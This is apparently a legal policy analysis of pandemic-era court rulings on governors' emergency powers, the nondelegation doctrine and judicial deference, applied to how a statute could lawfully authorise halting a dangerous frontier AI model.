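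Six of the seven justices thought that the 1945 act covered the pandemic. They rejected arguments that an emergency must be short or local, observing that a fire that burns for months is still an emergency. Justice David Viviano would have held that "public safety" in the act did not include public health, and he criticised his colleagues for not looking harder for a reading that avoided the constitutional question. His reading would have kept the act available for riots. The majority rejected it because a disease that had killed thousands of people in Michigan plainly endangered the public's safety. Once the others had settled the act's meaning, Viviano joined three of them in holding, 4–3, that it delegated too much power to the governor.

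### Why "reasonable" and "necessary" were not enough

Justice Stephen Markman, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that the broader a delegated power is, and the longer it can last, the more precise the legislature's instructions must be. The 1945 act gave the governor much of the police power, a state's general power to protect health, safety and property. Whitmer had used it to close schools and restaurants, ban the sale of carpet and paint, and prohibit boating and golf. The power would last until she decided the emergency was over.

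Markman found only two instructions limiting this power, that orders be "reasonable" and "necessary". "Reasonable" added almost nothing, because courts assume that a legislature never authorises unreasonable orders. "Necessary" added little more, because the goal was to protect life and property, and almost any activity puts one or the other at risk. He wrote that a governor could ban driving, for example, because drivers sometimes have accidents.

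Markman said the two words in Michigan's law might be enough for a narrower power. In 1991 the US Supreme Court had upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban a drug when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". But that law also required him to consider the drug's history of abuse, the scale of the abuse and the risk to public health, and to give 30 days' notice.

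Markman treated the 1945 act's lack of a deadline as part of the power's breadth. He acknowledged that duration seldom decides such cases, and that an unconstitutional delegation is still unconstitutional if it lasts only two days. A 28-day limit would therefore have made the act easier to defend, but the court might still have struck it down.

Chief Justice Bridget McCormack, joined by Justices Richard Bernstein and Megan Cavanagh, thought the majority had left out most of the act's instructions. The governor could act only in a public emergency that endangered public safety, and only to protect life and property or bring the emergency under control. She doubted that a legislature could be more specific about emergencies it could not predict. Before this case, she wrote, the Michigan and US Supreme Courts had struck down delegations only when a law gave no guidance. People could also challenge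 individual orders or ask a court to find that the emergency had ended. Voters could intervene too, and petitions to repeal the act and to recall Whitmer were already circulating.

Bernstein wrote separately that he had found the decision difficult because he worried about what a future governor might do with such power. But he thought any reconsideration of the doctrine was up to the US Supreme Court.

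McCormack's argument about precedent is stronger. Markman conceded that the US Supreme Court had struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935. Markman's driving example is also weak, because ordinary road accidents are not the kind of public crisis the act required. The majority's concern about duration is harder to answer. McCormack relied on courts to decide when an emergency was over, but litigation is slow. The plaintiffs in this case sued in May and did not get an answer until October.

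### Replacement orders and repeal

Whitmer's orders did not end on the day of the ruling. According to ICLE (2020), a legal education service for Michigan lawyers, the opinion had "no immediate legal effect" because the court had only answered a federal judge's questions. By October 13, the orders had "no continuing legal effect" (Page-Gourley, 2020, *Michigan Supreme Court*).

By then the state had replaced several of them. On October 5 the health director, Robert Gordon, issued an order on masks and gatherings under the public health code, which lets the director restrict gatherings to control an epidemic. The plaintiffs had also challenged earlier health department orders, but the court did not rule on those because, as McCormack noted, the federal judge had not asked about them. Businesses later argued that the health code also delegated too much power, and in 2023 a panel of the Michigan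 Court of Appeals agreed in a case brought by a banquet business.

The petition to repeal the 1945 act also succeeded. The legislature adopted it in July 2021, and Whitmer could not veto it because the proposal had come from voters. The court had already struck the act down, but repeal meant that a later court could not revive the act by overruling that decision.

### Governors who won

Other state supreme courts upheld similar closures. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (April 2020), a candidate's campaign committee and several businesses challenged Pennsylvania Governor Tom Wolf's order closing businesses that were not "life-sustaining". The state's emergency code listed disasters such as hurricanes and floods, followed by "other catastrophe". The challengers argued that a virus was nothing like the listed disasters, much as opponents of the federal eviction ban argued that it was nothing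 like fumigation. The court replied that the listed disasters shared little except the harm they cause, which a pandemic also causes. The code expressly let the governor control people's movements and the use of buildings in a disaster area. An emergency lasted 90 days, but the governor could renew it without the legislature's approval.

In *Beshear v. Acree* (November 2020), the Kentucky Supreme Court unanimously upheld Governor Andy Beshear's authority to declare and manage the emergency. Kentucky's legislature met for only part of the year, and only the governor could call it into special session. The court thought this arrangement showed that the governor was meant to lead in an emergency under the state constitution. The legislature had also recognised the COVID-19 emergency in a law it passed that spring.

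*Desrosiers v. Governor* (December 2020) is the hardest case to reconcile with Michigan's. The highest court of Massachusetts unanimously upheld Governor Charlie Baker's orders under a 1950 civil defence law, which covers emergencies arising from fire, flood, earthquake or "other natural causes" and gives the governor sweeping authority with no fixed end date. Markman had drawn support from a 1944 advisory opinion in which the same court warned against a similarly broad wartime law. But the court found that Baker's orders did not violate the separation of powers. It stressed that not every health problem would qualify as an emergency under the law, and that COVID-19 did because local authorities could not handle it alone.

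| State law | Time limit in 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin emergency management law | 60 days; only the legislature could extend | Repeated declarations unlawful |
| Michigan act of 1976 | 28 days; only the legislature could extend | New declaration for the same pandemic unlawful |
| Michigan act of 1945 | None; the governor decided when to stop | Act struck down |
| Pennsylvania emergency code | 90 days; the governor could renew | Orders upheld |
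| Kentucky emergency law | No fixed limit | Governor's authority upheld |
| Massachusetts act of 1950 | No fixed limit | Orders upheld |

The wording of the statutes explains most of these results. Evers and Whitmer had gone past deadlines that only their legislatures could extend, while the three governors who won had not. The wording does not explain why Michigan's 1945 act was struck down and the Massachusetts act was upheld, since both were old, broad and open-ended. Those rulings differed mainly because Michigan's court was stricter about how much power a legislature can delegate. A governor relying on such a law cannot be sure how strict a court will be.

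Pennsylvania and Kentucky later set tighter time limits on emergencies. Pennsylvania voters amended the state constitution in May 2021 to end an emergency after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Kentucky's legislature set a 30-day limit over Beshear's veto, and in August 2021 the state supreme court ordered a trial judge to lift an injunction blocking that limit. A governor of either state who wanted to halt an AI system would now face a shorter deadline than Evers did.

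### How a legislature may take power back

A time limit lets the legislature end an emergency by doing nothing, which is legally less risky than cancelling executive action itself. In June 2020 Pennsylvania's legislature passed a resolution ordering Governor Wolf to end his emergency. The state supreme court held in *Wolf v. Scarnati* that the resolution had no force until the governor had a chance to veto it. The 2021 amendment also let the legislature end an emergency without the governor's approval.

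Wisconsin's court took a similar view in *Evers v. Marklein* (2025), which did not concern an emergency. A legislative committee had blocked executive rules, including one against conversion therapy by licensed counsellors. The court struck down the committee's power to block rules because doing so changes people's legal rights, and the constitution requires both houses to pass such a change and send it to the governor. It also struck down the committee's power to suspend emergency rules, which Dallet had complained about in 2020. A Wisconsin agency that uses emergency rulemaking therefore faces less risk that a few legislators will undo its work, though it still has to follow the procedure.

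The ruling also raises a question about Wisconsin's emergency law, which lets the legislature extend or revoke an emergency by joint resolution. Both houses vote on a joint resolution, but the governor does not sign it, so a governor could now argue that a revocation is invalid. The 60-day expiry is much safer from legal challenge because it is in a statute enacted in the ordinary way.

### A state AI halt with a 60-day limit

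Wisconsin's governor could plausibly use the state's emergency law to halt AI. The law's definition of a disaster includes an event that threatens critical systems, "including computer, telecommunications, or agricultural systems", and during an emergency the governor may issue orders he or she considers necessary for the security of people and property. Such an improvised halt would be open to a nondelegation challenge because the power is so broad, a question the court did not decide in Fabick's case. Under Markman's reasoning, the 60-day limit would help the state defend the law.

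Suppose on March 1 criminals use a frontier model to shut down computers in several Wisconsin hospitals. The governor declares an emergency that day and orders the developer to stop serving the model to users in the state. The emergency can last until April 30. A state agency could instead issue the order to that one developer without rulemaking. An order to every developer of similar models would probably be a rule, because new companies could enter the class.

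On April 28 the hospitals are still repairing their systems, and the governor declares a second emergency over the continuing danger from the same model. The developer sues. It would probably win under the Fabick ruling, even if the new declaration described more recent attacks, because both declarations rest on the same condition. If a different model disrupted the state's water supply in May, the governor could probably declare a new emergency.

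An updated version of the first model would be a harder case. The virus was one continuing cause, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. A governor could argue that each release was a new danger, and the developer could reply that the state was still responding to the March attack. A halt statute should settle this, for example by stating whether a halt on one model also covers its successors and whether a new version restarts the emergency's time limit.

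To keep the halt in force lawfully, both houses would have to vote for an extension by April 30. If they voted on May 5, the emergency would already have expired, and the developer could have restored its service. An ordinary bill signed by the governor would be safer than a joint resolution, because after *Marklein* the developer could argue that the legislature cannot prolong a ban on its business without the governor's signature. A governor who wants the extension would have no reason to refuse to sign.

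The state could also start writing an emergency rule on March 1. By the estimates in Palm's case, the rule would be ready between March 13 and April 19, before the emergency ended, and could then last 150 days. But unless a statute explicitly let the agency restrict AI systems, the rule would fail for the same reason as Palm's travel ban, even if the agency followed the procedure correctly.

If a halt has a deadline, it may lapse while the model is still dangerous because legislators are away or cannot agree. A halt statute could reduce that risk by requiring the governor to call the legislature into session well before the deadline and by guaranteeing a vote in each house. Letting the governor renew the halt alone would be quicker, as it was in Pennsylvania, but it would make the law easier to challenge as an excessive delegation of legislative power in a state whose courts follow Michigan's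 approach.

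## Nondelegation and the wording of emergency triggers

A statute that expressly lets officials stop an AI system would overcome the major questions objection. It could still be challenged on the ground that defeated Michigan's 1945 emergency law, that the legislature gave away too much power. In his concurrence in the OSHA case, Justice Gorsuch wrote that the nondelegation doctrine prevents Congress from deliberately handing over its lawmaking power, while the major questions doctrine guards against "unintentional, oblique, or otherwise unlikely" transfers. May and Magloughlin's paper *NFIB v. OSHA* describes this as a new way to relate the two doctrines, because earlier cases had mostly used the major questions doctrine to limit how far courts deferred to agencies. On Gorsuch's account, if Congress speaks clearly, it has shown that it meant to delegate, and the only remaining question is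 whether the Constitution allows the delegation.

### The intelligible principle test

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, but officials must use judgment to apply the laws. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to give them discretion if it also gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts look for a general policy the agency must pursue and limits on its power. The guidance must be clear enough for judges and the public to tell whether the agency has obeyed it.

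Congress must give an agency more guidance when it delegates a broader power. An agency can define "country grain elevators" with hardly any guidance, but it needs more if its decisions will affect the whole economy. Even then the Court has been lenient. It has upheld laws that required agencies to regulate in the "public interest", set "just and reasonable" rates, or choose air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". In each case the judges used the rest of the statute to give the phrase a definite meaning.

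The two statutory provisions that the Supreme Court struck down for delegating too much power, both in 1935, came from the National Industrial Recovery Act, a law meant to fight the Great Depression. One let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court found that Congress had set no criterion for whether or when he should impose the ban. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries. In *Schechter Poultry*, the Court called his discretion "virtually unfettered". Congress had declared a national emergency in the act, but the Court said that extraordinary conditions "do not create or enlarge constitutional power".

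The oil case is the closer parallel to an AI halt. Congress had chosen the measure and the goods it covered, but did not specify what conditions would trigger it. A law that authorized the Secretary of Commerce to suspend frontier models without specifying when would have the same defect.

### Gundy and the stricter test

In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Court came close to abandoning the lenient approach. A 2006 law required sex offenders to register, but let the attorney general decide how far it applied to people convicted before it passed. The Court upheld the law 5–3. Justice Kagan, writing for four justices, read it as requiring the attorney general to register earlier offenders as soon as feasible, which left him little choice. Justice Alito cast the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the lenient approach if a majority wanted to.

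Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas. He argued that when Congress regulates private conduct, it must make the policy decisions itself and may leave others only to "fill up the details". In his view, Congress may also make a rule depend on a fact the executive finds, and it may give the executive wide discretion over matters that already belong partly to the president, such as foreign affairs. He would ask whether Congress had identified the facts officials must consider and the criteria for judging them.

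Justice Kavanaugh, who had not taken part in *Gundy*, soon expressed interest in the idea. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) write in *Summer 2026 Update*, a supplement to their administrative law textbook, that five justices then seemed to favor a stricter test, with Justice Barrett perhaps a sixth once she joined the Court.

### How the telephone subsidies survived

Those votes did not appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A 1996 law requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charge every quarter, and in the first quarter of 2022 it was 25.2% of the companies' revenue from interstate and international calls. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that the charge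 was a tax and that Congress had to set a rate or a cap. The Court rejected the challenge 6–3.

Kagan, writing for the majority, found the limits in the law's wording. Congress told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which sets a maximum as well as a minimum. She wrote that a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if 500 pizzas arrive. The law also identified who should benefit and limited the subsidies to services that are affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by most households.

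She also explained why a numeric cap would not necessarily limit an agency. Under the challengers' theory, Congress could let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion, a cap that would leave the agency free to do almost anything, but could not rely on tight limits stated in words.

The challengers objected that the law defines universal service as an "evolving" level of service, which they said let the FCC redefine its own task. Kagan replied that a programme tied to the technology of 1996 would have become obsolete. The FCC could change which services it paid for, but every new service had to meet the same criteria. This part of the ruling is the most useful for an AI law because it lets Congress set a fixed standard and leave an agency to keep the technical content current.

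Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, thought the criteria were too loose to restrain the FCC, which had gone from debating subsidies for touch-tone telephones to paying for Wi-Fi on school buses. He had a fair point about the text, since Congress told the FCC only to "consider" some of the criteria, and the FCC itself had said in 1997 that a service need not meet them all. The majority still read the criteria as mandatory, partly because courts should interpret a statute as constitutional if they can.

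Kavanaugh joined the majority and wrote that he no longer saw a pressing need for a stricter test, because the major questions doctrine and the end of deference to agencies' legal interpretations had already dealt with many of his concerns. He added that the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy. The *Harvard Law Review*'s commentary, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), predicted that challengers to the emergency tariffs would do better to argue about the statute's meaning, and they won on that argument in 2026.

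Hickman and colleagues conclude that the campaign for a stricter test is "losing steam". That seems right, but an AI halt would be a hard case for the government if the campaign revived. Even Thomas's narrow version of the doctrine, from his dissent in the tariff case, might cover an order stopping an American company from running its own model in the United States. Gorsuch's version is broader. He objected that the Constitution gives Congress all its legislative powers together, without marking some as free to delegate, in the opinions reprinted in May and Myers (2026), *Modern Administrative Law, 2026 Supplement*.

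Kavanaugh's remaining worry was agencies whose leaders the president cannot freely dismiss. He suggested either applying a stricter nondelegation test to these agencies or ending their leaders' protection from dismissal. In June 2026 the Court largely ended that protection by overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. Congress could still give an expert commission the power to halt AI, but it probably could not stop a president from firing the commission's members.

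The 2025 case also concerned a private company that helps the FCC estimate the fund's costs. The majority allowed the arrangement because the company only makes recommendations and the FCC decides. By contrast, a federal appeals court held in 2026 that Congress had given a private horse-racing body too much power because the body could investigate and punish people without the supervising agency's approval. A halt statute could therefore use private laboratories to test models, but an official should decide whether the results meet the trigger.

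### Letting the executive find the fact

Long before the intelligible principle test, Congress passed laws that set out a consequence in advance but took effect only if the executive found that a specified event had happened. Lawyers call this conditional legislation.

In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court approved a law that made trade restrictions depend on a presidential proclamation. During the Napoleonic Wars, Congress provided that if either Britain or France stopped violating America's neutral trade, and the other did not follow within three months, trade restrictions would revive against the country that had not stopped. President Madison proclaimed that France had complied. Officials later seized a cargo that the *Aurora* had brought from Liverpool, and the cargo's owner argued that Congress had let a presidential proclamation make law. The Court saw no reason why Congress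 could not revive a law conditionally.

*Field v. Clark* (1892) went further. A tariff act admitted sugar, coffee and some other goods free of duty, but told the president to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American products he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The act specified the duties that would then apply. The majority held that the president was only identifying the event on which Congress's decision depended. Two justices objected that he was exercising legislative power. Their objection had some merit, because deciding what is "unreasonable" calls for a judgment, while whether France has changed its policy is roughly a question of fact.

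Both cases concerned foreign trade, where even Gorsuch allows more discretion, so they are weaker support for a domestic AI halt. But Gorsuch's *Gundy* dissent also cites a domestic example, the Brooklyn Bridge. Congress authorised the bridge on condition that the Secretary of War found it would not obstruct ships on the East River, and the Court upheld this in 1883. A law would follow the same pattern if it let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model after finding that it had caused a defined kind of disaster.

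Congress has also used much vaguer triggers. In a 1794 act, which Kavanaugh cites, it let President Washington stop ships from leaving port whenever "in his opinion, the public safety shall so require". But he could do so only while Congress was not in session, and the embargo would lapse fifteen days after Congress met again. The first Congresses were evidently willing to rely on the president's judgment if they could soon decide the matter themselves.

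### Who decides what the trigger means

Once Congress has written a trigger, people will argue about what it means. For forty years, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a rule known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

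The change matters most for technical terms. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of a dispute over electric motors. An energy law regulated "small electric motors", which the Department of Energy defined as motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's definition. Today the judges would probably choose between the two readings themselves.

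Congress can keep courts from writing their own definition of a particular term by expressly giving an agency the power to define it. A court would then check whether the agency had stayed within that power and reasoned properly. The power must be broad enough to cover later changes in technology, because an agency with authority to update a computing threshold might not be able to replace it with a test of what models can do. But if Congress lets the agency define the term however it likes, the nondelegation problem returns.

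Independent interpretation by courts can also help the government. In the telephone case, the majority cited *Loper Bright* in reading the law more strictly than the FCC long had, and the stricter reading helped save the law. An agency cannot save a law this way itself, because the Court held in 2001 that an agency cannot repair an unconstitutional delegation by promising to use its power sparingly.

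### Three ways to write a trigger

A law could make the same power to halt AI depend on a broad finding, a numerical threshold or a defined event. The ratings below are estimates for a law that expressly authorises suspension.

| Trigger | Sample wording | Constitutional risk | Chance of missing a real emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest finding | The Secretary may suspend an AI system when the public interest requires it | Moderate now; high under Gorsuch's test | Low |
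| Fixed computing threshold | The Secretary may suspend any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations | Low if suspension is automatic; moderate if the Secretary can choose | High |
| Defined incident | The Secretary may suspend a model that has caused a listed kind of harm; the agency defines technical terms by rule | Low now; low to moderate under Gorsuch's test | Moderate |

Precedent supports the public-interest trigger. In 1943 the Court upheld the FCC's power to regulate broadcasters in the public interest because the purpose and requirements of the communications law gave the phrase meaning. Justice Kagan repeated in 2025 that such words refer to a statute's own purposes, not to the general welfare. Courts could apply this reasoning to uphold a halt law that described the dangers it was meant to prevent. A one-sentence law would give judges little basis for interpreting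 the phrase, and they would expect more guidance for a power that could stop a whole industry.

As written, this trigger would cover almost any emergency, but judges might uphold it by reading it narrowly. If a court decided that "public interest" in an AI law meant preventing deaths and damage to essential services, it could strike down an order to stop a model from manipulating financial markets. Officials might not learn of that limit until after they had issued the order.

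A computing threshold is much easier to apply. Developers can measure the number of calculations used in training and estimate it beforehand, so they can tell whether the law will cover a model before they train it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10²⁶ operations as a provisional threshold for reporting, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ have "high impact capabilities".

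The precise number protects the law from a constitutional challenge less than it seems to, because it determines which models the government may stop but not when it should stop one. Congress would have made the whole decision if the law required every model above that number to shut down. But if the Secretary could choose among those models without a criterion, the law would resemble the one in the oil case, and Kagan's $5 trillion example suggests that a figure alone would not save it.

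The practical problem is worse, because computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do, and what it can do is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. As training methods improve, newer models below the threshold can match older models above it. The United States had this problem when it defined supercomputers by processing speed for export controls. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and the controls were ineffective for several years.

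California's vetoed bill shows how hard it is to set a better numerical threshold. An early version also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so it would have covered later models that needed less computing. The final version dropped this and covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, dangerous models might have fallen below the cost threshold, and the law would no longer have covered them.

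The defined-incident trigger fits conditional legislation best. Suppose Congress lists three events: an AI system shuts down a hospital, interrupts a city's water or power for more than a day, or gives someone substantial help with a biological attack. The Secretary determines whether one has happened and which model was responsible. The agency can define "substantial help" and update the methods for tracing an attack to a model, but it cannot add job losses or offensive speech to the list. The telephone law similarly allowed the content to change under fixed criteria. Gorsuch might still object if the agency's definitions settled most of the difficult cases.

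Its weakness is that it requires harm to have happened already. If tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the Secretary would have to wait for an attack before acting. Congress could add a second trigger based on the results of specified tests. But developers generally cannot measure what a model can do until they have trained it, so test results would better support an order against releasing or running a model than an order against starting to train one. For new training runs, a computing threshold could determine which companies must notify the government and schedule tests, without also having to define the emergency.

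Updating definitions by rule can be slow too. Public notice and comment take several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. The good-cause exception can shorten the process. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau waived the usual 30-day wait before an interim rule on advanced AI chips took effect. A halt statute would be more reliable if it expressly allowed urgent updates to take effect immediately, with public comment afterwards.

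No list will cover every danger, so Congress might want a broader trigger for unforeseen ones, such as "an imminent threat of comparable harm". Judges would interpret "comparable" in light of the listed events, much as they read the CDC's catch-all clause in light of the measures listed before it. The phrase would give the Secretary some discretion without making the power unlimited. Congress could further reduce the constitutional risk by following the example of 1794 and making any halt under the broader trigger expire quickly. A finding of imminent threat might support a 14-day halt, and a longer one would require a listed incident, a failed test or a vote of Congress.

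## How judicial deference declined as the pandemic lengthened

Even if a statute clearly grants an emergency power, a court may have to decide how closely to check how officials used it. Deference is a court's readiness to accept the government's judgment instead of forming its own. In the spring of 2020, most judges deferred heavily to governors and health officers. By the following spring, the Supreme Court had repeatedly blocked state limits on worship, though governments were still winning most other cases.

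### Jacobson and the first months of the pandemic

Officials defending their orders in early 2020 relied heavily on a case about smallpox vaccination. A Massachusetts law let local boards of health require vaccination if they thought it necessary for public health or safety, and set a $5 fine for adults who refused. The Cambridge board ordered residents vaccinated in February 1902, when smallpox was spreading in the city, and Henning Jacobson refused. At trial he offered to prove that vaccines often caused injury and that one had made him seriously ill as a child, but the judge excluded the evidence.

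The Supreme Court upheld a compulsory vaccination law in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that legislatures, not courts or juries, should choose between competing medical theories. A court could strike down a health law only if it had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or was "beyond all question, a plain, palpable invasion" of constitutional rights. Harlan added that courts could step in if officials acted arbitrarily or went far beyond what safety required. He gave the example of an adult whose poor health would make vaccination cruel.

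The Massachusetts legislature had expressly authorised compulsory vaccination, so the board in *Jacobson* clearly had the power to require it. The case is therefore little help to officials who find a new power in an old general statute. It supports deference on whether a measure is needed once a legislature has authorised that measure.

In 2020 many officials and judges treated Harlan's test as a general rule for emergencies. Nevada argued that courts had to uphold any emergency health measure that passed it. New Hampshire went further and claimed that courts had no oversight of its governor's emergency powers, The College Fix reported. *Safe at Home?* quotes the Sixth Circuit, which wrote in a case about closed gyms that a "chorus of judicial voices" had reaffirmed the old principle that year. Some courts relaxed their usual standards for orders that restricted abortion, according to *Shifting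 Standards of Judicial Review During the Coronavirus Pandemic*.

Law professors Lindsay Wiley and Stephen Vladeck argued against this approach in *Coronavirus, Civil Liberties, and the Courts* (2020). They thought courts should apply their ordinary constitutional tests in an emergency instead of suspending them. Suspension is premised on a short crisis, and nobody knew how long the pandemic would last. It is also unnecessary, because the ordinary tests already let governments restrict people more when the public need is greater. Blackstone Today's *John Marshall Harlan, Associate Justice* (2020) reproduces the passage containing their most important objection, that courts may be the only institution able to resist overreach by the other branches.

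### Five rulings on worship

Cases about worship show the change most clearly because the Supreme Court ruled repeatedly on similar limits between May 2020 and April 2021. In the five rulings that mark the main steps, worshippers had asked for an emergency injunction while their lawsuits continued. Courts usually review a rule leniently if it treats religious and comparable secular activities alike, but if it treats religion worse, the state must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, a test called strict scrutiny.

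| Date | Case | Limit on worship | Activities with looser limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 29, 2020 | *South Bay v. Newsom* (California) | 25% of capacity, up to 100 people | Shops, restaurants, offices | Limit stayed in force, 5–4 |
| Jul 24, 2020 | *Calvary Chapel v. Sisolak* (Nevada) | 50 people | Casinos, bars, gyms | Limit stayed in force, 5–4 |
| Nov 25, 2020 | *Roman Catholic Diocese v. Cuomo* (New York) | 10 or 25 people, depending on the zone | "Essential" businesses, and many others in 25-person zones | Limits blocked, 5–4 |
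| Feb 5, 2021 | *South Bay v. Newsom*, second ruling | No indoor services where infection rates were highest; no indoor singing | Shops and some other businesses | Ban on services blocked, 6–3; singing ban stayed in force |
| Apr 9, 2021 | *Tandon v. Newsom* (California) | Three households at a home gathering | Shops, hair salons, restaurants | Limit blocked, 5–4 |

In the first case, *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2020), Chief Justice Roberts compared church services to concerts, lectures and films, which faced similar or stricter limits. He thought supermarkets and banks were different because people there do not gather in large groups or stay close together for long. He wrote that officials dealing with scientific uncertainty needed "especially broad" latitude and that judges lacked the expertise to second-guess them. He cited *Jacobson* for the principle that the Constitution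 leaves public health mainly to elected state officials. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that restaurants, offices and hair salons were comparable to churches and that this church had agreed to take the same precautions as those businesses.

Roberts's distinction did not fit the Nevada case well, since gamblers also gather in large groups and stay for hours. The Court refused the church's request without giving reasons. Dissenting in *Calvary Chapel Dayton Valley v. Sisolak* (2020), Justice Alito argued that courts may have to tolerate "very blunt rules" at the start of an emergency, when officials lack time and information. Four months later, he argued, courts should expect policies that take more careful account of constitutional rights.

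The New York ruling, *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (2020), was the first that the worshippers won. The majority applied strict scrutiny and found the caps far tighter than necessary. The caps were the same whatever the size of the building, although two of the affected churches could seat more than 1,000 people. The diocese had also held services at 25% or 33% of capacity for months without an outbreak. The majority accepted that judges are not public health experts, but held that judges must still seriously examine whether such a drastic measure was needed.

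Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that the reasoning of Roberts's *South Bay* opinion had "expired", because it rested on how new the disease was. He also thought lower courts had misread *Jacobson*. In his view, the 1905 Court had applied the ordinary test for the right Jacobson claimed, and the burden was modest because Jacobson could pay a fine worth about $140 today. Roberts answered that his opinion had discussed *Jacobson* in one sentence. He agreed that New York's caps seemed "unduly restrictive", but saw no need for an injunction because the state had just moved the affected neighbourhoods into a zone with looser limits.

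By February 2021 Roberts was willing to block a state restriction. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (2021), he saw no basis for overriding California's finding that singing indoors spread the virus, but he rejected the state's decision that no one could safely worship in even the largest cathedral. "Deference, though broad, has its limits," he wrote. Justice Kagan objected that California had also moved theatres, lectures and political meetings outdoors, on the advice of experts whose findings were essentially undisputed.

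In *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021) the majority turned these rulings into a general test. A state must pass strict scrutiny whenever it treats any comparable secular activity better than religious exercise. Activities are comparable if they pose similar risks. If the state lets shops open with precautions, it must show that worship would be more dangerous with the same precautions. California had limited every home gathering, secular or religious, to three households, which Kagan considered equal treatment. She added that the trial court had found home gatherings riskier than shopping because people talk longer, ventilation is poorer and guests are less likely to wear masks. The challengers had not disputed those findings.

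### Time, unequal treatment or a new justice

Most justices' votes in the worship cases did not change with time, although Alito's account is sensible and many commentators have adopted a version of it. Reason's *Why Didn't COVID-19 Kill the Constitution?* says that judges were at first afraid of the virus, like everyone else, and reluctant to interfere. But Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh would have blocked California's limit in May 2020, about three months into the pandemic, and Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan voted for the state in all five cases. Only Roberts changed position, and he sided with California again in *Tandon*.

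The danger had not faded by the time New York lost. According to Breyer's dissent, new confirmed cases in the state had risen from about 700 a day at the end of the summer to more than 4,800 a day in the week before the ruling. Officials knew more about the virus by then, and the diocese could point to months of safe services. That may have made it easier for judges to reject the caps, but it did not persuade the three justices who had supported the states from the beginning.

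New York's caps were also much tighter than California's or Nevada's, and both Kavanaugh and Roberts thought this mattered. In February 2021 the Court still let California limit services to 25% of capacity, the same percentage as in May 2020. But severity and unequal treatment do not explain all the rulings. The Court let Nevada's rule stand even though it plainly favoured casinos over churches, and blocked California's household limit, which covered secular gatherings in homes as well as religious ones.

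Justice Barrett's arrival explains more of the decline. She replaced Justice Ginsburg in October 2020, and The Regulatory Review's *Religious Freedom or Pandemic Safety?* (2021) notes that Ginsburg had cast the fifth vote for the California and Nevada limits. If Ginsburg had still been on the Court and voted as before, the New York and *Tandon* applications would probably have failed 5–4. California's ban on indoor worship services would still have fallen, because Roberts voted against it.

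Lower courts divided similarly. In *Free Exercise Partisanship* (2022), Rothschild surveyed federal decisions on pandemic bans on religious gatherings. No Democratic appointees sided with the religious plaintiffs, compared with 66% of Republican appointees and 82% of Trump appointees. In religious-freedom cases unrelated to the pandemic, the figures over five years were 10%, 49% and 72%, according to a news report reposted in adamfoxie's *Religious Affiliations of Fed Judges tell Their Vote* (2022).

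These figures do not prove that judges were following a party, because presidents choose judges partly for their legal views, including on religious freedom, and the cases were not identical. The gap was already wide outside the pandemic, so much of the change in the worship cases was probably a change in the law of religion. Emergency measures that do not restrict worship may therefore not lose as much deference.

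### How most challenges ended

The best systematic count of pandemic rulings comes from Michelle Mello, David Jiang and Wendy Parmet, who examined court decisions from March 2020 to March 2023 on measures such as closures, gathering limits, eviction bans, and mask and vaccine mandates. Stanford Health Policy's *US Court Rulings Constrain Public Health Powers During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that challengers filed more than 1,000 lawsuits and that 112 succeeded on at least one claim, a success rate of about 11% at most. The winners mostly argued either that an order violated religious freedom or that officials had exceeded the authority a legislature gave them.

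Mok and Posner, in *Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts*, reached a similar result for a narrower group of cases, of which governments lost 14.2%. An earlier draft, which Posner summarised on his website, put the figure at 13.7% for non-religious civil-liberties claims in federal courts up to June 29, 2021. Religious organisations won 37.4% of the time, compared with 12.7% for non-religious ones, according to a HeraldNet column, *During covid, judges' partisan splits become clear*.

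The number of successful suits is an imperfect measure of how often governments overreached. Officials sometimes loosened a rule before a court could decide on it. New York changed its zones after the diocese had applied to the Supreme Court, and California revised its household limit soon after the *Tandon* application. If a case ends because the rule is no longer in force, the challengers may get what they wanted without being counted as winners. But the 112 successes also include suits in which the challenger won on only one of several claims.

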